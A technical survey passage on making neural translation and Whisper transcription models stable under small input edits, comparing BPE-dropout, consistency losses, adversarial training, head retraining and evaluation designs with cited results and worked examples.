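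Ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) splits a word the same way every time, so a model learns little about the smaller pieces that appear when someone mistypes it. In a Finnish example from *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), one wrong letter in "tuntuu" ("seems") changed the translation from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably".

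Taku Kudo's *Subword Regularization* (2018) trains the model on randomly sampled splits of each sentence, which a separate language model must propose. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) gets a similar effect from the ordinary list of merges by ignoring each possible merge with a small probability, usually 0.1, at each step of the segmentation. With the toy vocabulary from earlier, "lower" normally becomes "low" and "er", but sometimes "lo", "w" and "er". After training, the model uses the ordinary splits.

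Provilkov and colleagues tested standard-size Transformers on correct text and on text with a typing error in about 10% of the words. The BLEU scores were:

| Languages and training pairs | BPE, correct | BPE, misspelled | BPE-dropout, correct | BPE-dropout, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 4.5 million | 32.69 | 29.71 | 34.19 | 32.03 |
| English–German, 4.5 million | 27.41 | 24.45 | 28.01 | 26.03 |
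| English–French, 4 million | 33.38 | 30.30 | 33.85 | 32.13 |
| English–French, 16 million | 34.37 | 31.23 | 34.82 | 32.94 |

Misspellings lower the score by about 2 points instead of about 3, even though the models saw no artificial typing errors in training. Translation takes only about 3% longer, but training can take much longer. The English–French model with 4 million pairs needed 600,000 batches instead of 100,000. With 16 million pairs, varying only the source side required no extra batches, while varying both sides lowered the score on correct text to 33.66.

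Niu and colleagues also measured how closely the two outputs of a pair agree, which BLEU against a reference translation doesn't show. They computed BLEU between the translations of the clean and the altered text. BPE-dropout raised this consistency score from 60.6 to 70.7 for English–German text with typing errors, and from 73.3 to 80.0 when they changed the capitalisation of about half the sentences. It didn't consistently improve translation quality on real noisy text from the internet. They suspect this is because their training data already contained the common misspellings.

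The idea for BPE-dropout came from a property of the BPE algorithm, not from inspecting a model. Provilkov and colleagues examined the learned input vectors afterwards and found that those of rare tokens no longer formed a separate group. There is little reason to expect the method to help with the "sehr" pair, because adding an adverb doesn't change how any other word splits.

A model that reads single characters or bytes doesn't have the problem of changing splits. Provilkov and colleagues cite Cherry and colleagues (2018), who found that character-level translation models tend to be better if they train long enough, but need more computation to train and use. If a subword has four letters on average, the character sequence is four times as long, and self-attention computes 16 times as many scores. But character input doesn't guarantee stability. Belinkov and Bisk found character-based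 models brittle on noisy text.

### Training the two runs to agree

If the hidden states of the two runs diverge without any change in segmentation, one can train the model to give similar predictions for both inputs. The usual tool is a consistency loss. For a minimal pair $x$ and $x'$ with the correct next words $y$ and $y'$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(y\mid x)-\log P'(y'\mid x')+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P')+D_{\text{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)\Big]$$

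where $P$ and $P'$ are the model's probabilities for the next word in the two runs. The first two terms are the ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards correct words. The third term penalises disagreement, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Suppose that "relieved" is the correct third word in both members of the "sehr" pair, and that the model gives these probabilities (invented numbers):

| | "relieved" | "easier" | Other |
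|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Edited run | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.7-\ln 0.4=1.27$. The two divergences are

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.208,\qquad 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.234$$

Their average is 0.221, so with $\alpha=5$ the penalty is 1.11 and the total loss is 2.38. If both runs gave "relieved" only 0.2 and "easier" 0.7, the penalty would be zero, but the cross-entropy would rise to 3.22. With $\alpha$ above about 8.8, this consistently wrong model would have a lower loss than the one that gets one of the two sentences right. A model that is right in both runs still has the lowest loss, but a large $\alpha$ can favour agreement over accuracy during training.

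*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this loss to two runs on the same input. The runs differ because dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With $\alpha=5$, R-Drop raised a Transformer's average BLEU over eight small translation tasks from 32.4 to 34.7. On the larger WMT 2014 English–German task, the score rose from 29.1 to 30.9. For German–English, weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave 36.1, 37.3 and 37.0, compared with 34.6 without R-Drop. Each training step processes every sentence twice, and the model needs more steps to converge.

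R-Drop was motivated by a mismatch between training with dropout and translating without it. Liang and colleagues tested quality but did not test edited inputs, so the gains don't show that R-Drop reduces volatility. The loss also works with two different inputs. *An Empirical Study of Consistency Regularization for End-to-End Speech-to-Text Translation* (2023) describes a version by Gao and colleagues that compares the prediction from a sentence with the prediction from its translation. For minimal pairs, the penalty would leave out the expected change, since "very" should appear in only one of the two outputs.

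An alternative is to penalise the distance between hidden states. Liang and colleagues argue against this because that distance isn't on the same scale as the probabilities that training is meant to improve. A distance penalty would also suppress the many differences between states that don't affect the choice of word.

### Adversarial stability training

In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) worked on both the encoder's states and the decoder's output. Their evidence of a problem came from the translations, 70% of which changed when they replaced one word with a synonym in each sentence of a Chinese–English test set. One of the changed translations lost the word "difficulties".

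Their method makes an altered copy of each training sentence, either by replacing about one word in five or by adding slight random noise to all the input vectors. It then adds two objectives to the ordinary one. The first trains the decoder to produce the original sentence's translation from the altered copy. In the second, a separate network, the discriminator, is trained to detect from the encoder's states whether a sentence is altered, and the encoder is trained to prevent this.

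On the Chinese–English validation set, the recurrent model improved from 41.4 BLEU to 43.6 with word replacement and 44.4 with noise. Training on the word-replaced sentences without the discriminator was enough to reach 42.9. Training was also unstable, and scores dropped by as much as 7 points before recovering.

Because the discriminator classifies one sentence at a time, it provides only a weak guarantee that the hidden states in a minimal pair will be similar. The state of "erleichtert" can still differ greatly between the two sentences even if the discriminator can't distinguish altered sentences from normal ones as a group.

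The word replacements are a greater concern. Cheng and colleagues intended the new words to be similar in meaning to the old ones, and chose each with a probability proportional to $e^{\cos}$, where the cosine compares the input vectors of the old and new words. This formula hardly favours similar words, because a close synonym with a cosine of 0.8 is only 2.2 times as likely as an unrelated word with a cosine of 0, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains far more unrelated words than synonyms. If the software follows the printed formula, most replacements change the meaning of the sentence but not the required translation.

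Cheng and colleagues' later test has the same flaw. They replaced five random words in each sentence, in a corpus that averages 22 Chinese words per sentence, and scored the output against the original reference, so a model that faithfully translated the new words would lose points. The ordinary model scored 21.0 BLEU, the one trained with noise 24.6, and the one trained with word replacement 30.4. Some of the gain may come from guessing the original words from context, and some from ignoring words that are actually in the input.

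One could instead limit attention's sensitivity by design, using the distance-based attention that Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih developed from a mathematical analysis of the layer. This puts a bound on the worst case, which needn't reduce the effect of an ordinary edit to the input. Changing the attention formula also means training a new model.

### Close decisions

Du and colleagues found that rounding changes a token mainly when the margin between candidate words is tiny, so their software repeats the final matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the margin falls below 0.001. This affected 0.7–1.4% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time with small batches. On one type of GPU, the share of prompts with the same output in both 16-bit formats rose by 22 to 36 percentage points.

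When Du and colleagues extended the 32-bit calculation to earlier layers, agreement fell from 63% to 44%. The original benefit also disappeared with batches of eight or more. All of these models were decoder-only.

For most minimal pairs, recomputing small leads at higher precision doesn't address what changes the output. The invented leads in the "sehr" pair, +0.08 and −0.07, are both far larger in size than 0.001, so the software wouldn't recompute either. If it did, it would find the same shift of 0.15, because the edit causes it. Higher precision helps if the output also changes when one reruns the original input under different conditions.

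Minimum Bayes risk decoding deals with close decisions by comparing complete translations. It picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the other likely candidates:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in C}\sum_{y'\in C}p(y'\mid x)\,u(y,y')$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates and $u$ measures similarity. As an invented example, suppose the candidates are "I am easier and modest" with probability 0.40, "I am relieved and modest" with 0.35, and "I feel relieved and modest" with 0.25. Let the similarity be 1 for identical sentences, 0.8 between the two with "relieved", and 0.4 otherwise. The probability-weighted similarities sum to 0.64, 0.71 and 0.69, so the second sentence is chosen, although the first is the most probable.

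This helps when the correct sense is spread over several wordings. With only two candidates, the method still picks the more probable one, so its choice flips at the same point as before. It also compares every pair of candidates, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates. The method comes from general decision theory. Average quality scores don't measure whether it makes the outputs of a minimal pair more alike.

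There is stronger evidence for a related remedy for bad translations, which is to generate several alternatives and use a quality metric to choose among them. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins did this, using the model's own probabilities to find the suspicious cases, not hidden states or attention.

### Retraining or damping a few heads

Whisper provides the clearest case of a remedy that follows from an internal finding. Wang and colleagues retrained only the three groups of decoder heads that they had identified by masking, on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts:

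| Whisper large-v3 | Clips with invented text | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three head groups masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three groups retrained, 3 passes | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three groups retrained, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

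Five passes removed most of the invented text with almost no downside. Retraining the whole decoder made the model unusable, presumably because it learned to output no text for any audio.

The experiment doesn't prove that the three groups caused the problem. Wang and colleagues compared retraining them with retraining the whole decoder, but retraining three other groups would have been a better control, since training fewer weights disturbs the model less whichever weights are chosen. They also selected the heads and the number of passes using the same street sounds they used for the final figures.

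*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* changes the decoder's states instead of its weights. The method pairs noise clips that lead to invented text with noise clips that Whisper correctly leaves blank, and subtracts the hidden states of the second from those of the first. It then finds the few directions $B$ that account for most of the differences, and removes them while the model runs:

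$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

For large-v3, the paper uses four directions in decoder layer 28. Always applying the projection lowered the share of clips with invented text from 44.3% to 1.5% on a held-out set of environmental sounds. But on a set of clean speech used to choose the settings, it made Whisper reject 9.7% of the recordings as silence. Applying it only when Whisper detects possible silence reduced these rejections to 1.9%, but left 8.4% of the environmental clips with invented text.

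A less invasive use of the same information is to flag outputs for review. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's decoder states to separate perfect transcripts from very bad ones. The best probe was right 93.4% of the time on audiobook recordings and 88.1% on a more varied collection. Detecting a single wrong word would be much harder than separating these extremes.

Retraining a few heads makes sense for a translation model if patching the same heads restores the right word in many different pairs. The arithmetic results suggest the gains may be small, since attempts to repair whole models by steering or retraining layers recovered at most 12% of the flipped answers. Attribution maps aren't a ready-made substitute. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used them to improve their student models, but those maps came from the correct translation, which nobody has in ordinary use.

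### Cleaning the training data

If one output copies a memorised translation, the obvious remedy is to filter the bad pair and any near-duplicates out of the training data. This idea comes from the models' behaviour and from training experiments with false pairs, like those of Raunak and colleagues, not from attention or hidden states.

Wang and colleagues cite Distil-Whisper, a speech recogniser by Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), as a case where filtering may have worked. It was trained only on transcripts from the original Whisper that had a low enough error rate, and it hallucinated less on long recordings. It is also smaller than the original, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement. By contrast, the distilled translation models that Dankers and Raunak studied produced more repetitive hallucinations than ordinary models did.

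Deduplication probably has a smaller effect, because the model in *Finding Memo* also memorised examples that occurred only once. The retraining in *Memorisation Cartography* showed that removing memorised examples can even do harm.

*AdvAug* (2020) suggests the opposite approach, adding variety to the training data. It attributes volatility to training sets that aren't diverse enough and to models that can memorise them. Because automatically generated adversarial sentences turned out to be unnatural, it creates the new examples as vectors near those of real examples instead of as text.

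### Has scale done more than diagnosis?

One could argue that this effort is unnecessary, because larger models and broader data have done more for stability than any analysis of hidden states. For example, BPE-dropout's gain on clean text shrank as the training data grew. Two of the 2026 tests on reasoning questions also support this argument. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was more stable than smaller open models.

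Other evidence shows that larger models can still be sensitive to small changes in their input. In *TOKDRIFT* (2025), superficial edits to program code still flipped some results of a 70-billion-parameter model. In Peters and Martins's 2024 translation tests, most of the larger systems changed their wording on untidy posts about as much as the small one did.

With Whisper, the largest model was the worst on two of three collections of sounds without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* gives these rates for the unmodified models:

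| Model | Environmental sounds | City sounds | Mixed sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.5% | 12.3% | 21.4% |
| Medium | 26.5% | 14.5% | 42.0% |
| Large-v3 | 44.3% | 76.1% | 21.4% |

The 76.1% is lower than the 99.97% that Wang and colleagues measured on the same city sounds, probably because this paper left Whisper's built-in silence filter on. Large-v3 is a later release with different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it shows that a larger model that transcribes speech well can be much more prone to a particular failure than a smaller one.

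Scale and broader data probably account for most of the improvement in average quality and in handling typing errors. Diagnosis has helped with narrow, frequent failures in existing models that are too expensive to retrain. Neither approach has produced a measured improvement on single-word edits in translation.

### Models that ignore too much

Any remedy that makes a model less sensitive can also make it ignore differences that matter. In the extreme case, the retrained Whisper decoder made no more noise errors but recognised no speech. A translation model may stop responding to a negation, a number or a name. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) illustrates the need for robustness with a Chinese sentence in which "he" becomes "she". That edit should change only the pronoun in the translation, and a model that ignored the edit would get the pronoun wrong.

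A consistency score alone can't detect a model that ignores its input. A model that produced the same sentence for every input would get a perfect 100 on the measure that Niu and colleagues use. They recognise that a robust model can vary its wording and so score lower, but high scores from models that ignore their input matter more once training rewards consistency.

The test therefore needs edits that should change the meaning substantially next to edits that should not. Ideally, both kinds are in the same position and have the same number of tokens:

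| German input | Expected English |
|---|---|
| Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. | I am relieved and very modest. |
| Ich bin erleichtert und ziemlich bescheiden. | I am relieved and fairly modest. |
| Ich bin erleichtert und nicht bescheiden. | I am relieved and not modest. |

For each edit, one records two things. The response rate is the share of pairs in which the required change appears, such as "not" in the last sentence. The preservation rate is the share in which everything else stays the same or changes only as the grammar requires. Three models might score as follows (invented numbers):

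| Model | Response to negations, numbers and names | Preservation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98% | 80% |
| Retrained, version A | 98% | 91% |
| Retrained, version B | 88% | 95% |

Version B is the most consistent but fails to respond to one in eight important edits, so version A is the better model. Reporting results for negations, numbers and names separately is useful, because a good result on numbers could otherwise hide a bad one on negation.

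The logits can reveal a problem before the output becomes wrong. If the logit for "not" was 6 higher than the logit for "very" before retraining and is only 0.5 higher afterwards, the output is still correct, but a slightly different sentence might lose the negation. To prevent this, one can include such edits in the training data with their own correct translations, and apply the consistency penalty only to the words that should stay the same.

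### From symptoms to a first remedy

The table below lists the diagnoses in the order to rule them out, with the checks that take the least effort near the top. The first row that fits a large share of the volatile pairs determines what to try.

| Observation | First remedy | Evidence that it worked on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The original input alone gives different outputs when run twice | Run sentences singly in 32-bit arithmetic, or recompute close decisions | Repeated inputs give identical outputs |
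| One output copies all or part of a training translation | Remove that pair and its near-duplicates, then retrain | Similar sentences no longer trigger it, and removing random pairs doesn't have the same effect |
| Most volatile edits change how a word splits | BPE-dropout on the source side | Volatility falls mainly for edits that change a split |
| The two words are nearly tied, and the shift is no larger than in the control pairs | Choose among several candidates, and add training sentences that separate the two senses | The correct word has a larger lead in new sentences |
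| The shift is large, and patching the same few heads restores the word in many pairs | Retrain only those heads | It works better than retraining as many other heads |
| The shift is large, with no common location | Consistency training on that kind of edit | Volatility also falls for edit words that were not in the training pairs |

In every case, the unseen pairs should come from new sentences, and some should use new edit words. If the model trained on pairs with "ziemlich" and "jetzt", for instance, the test should include pairs with "bereits". The response rate for negations, numbers and names must not fall.

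The test should also cover all the unseen pairs, not only those that were volatile before. Suppose 130 of 1,000 pairs are volatile in the old model. A new model trained in the same way from a different random start might also have 130 volatile pairs, but only 60 of the same ones. Seventy of the original failures would then seem fixed, even though the total hadn't changed. The remedy has worked only if the retrained model has clearly fewer volatile pairs than models retrained for just as long without the remedy.
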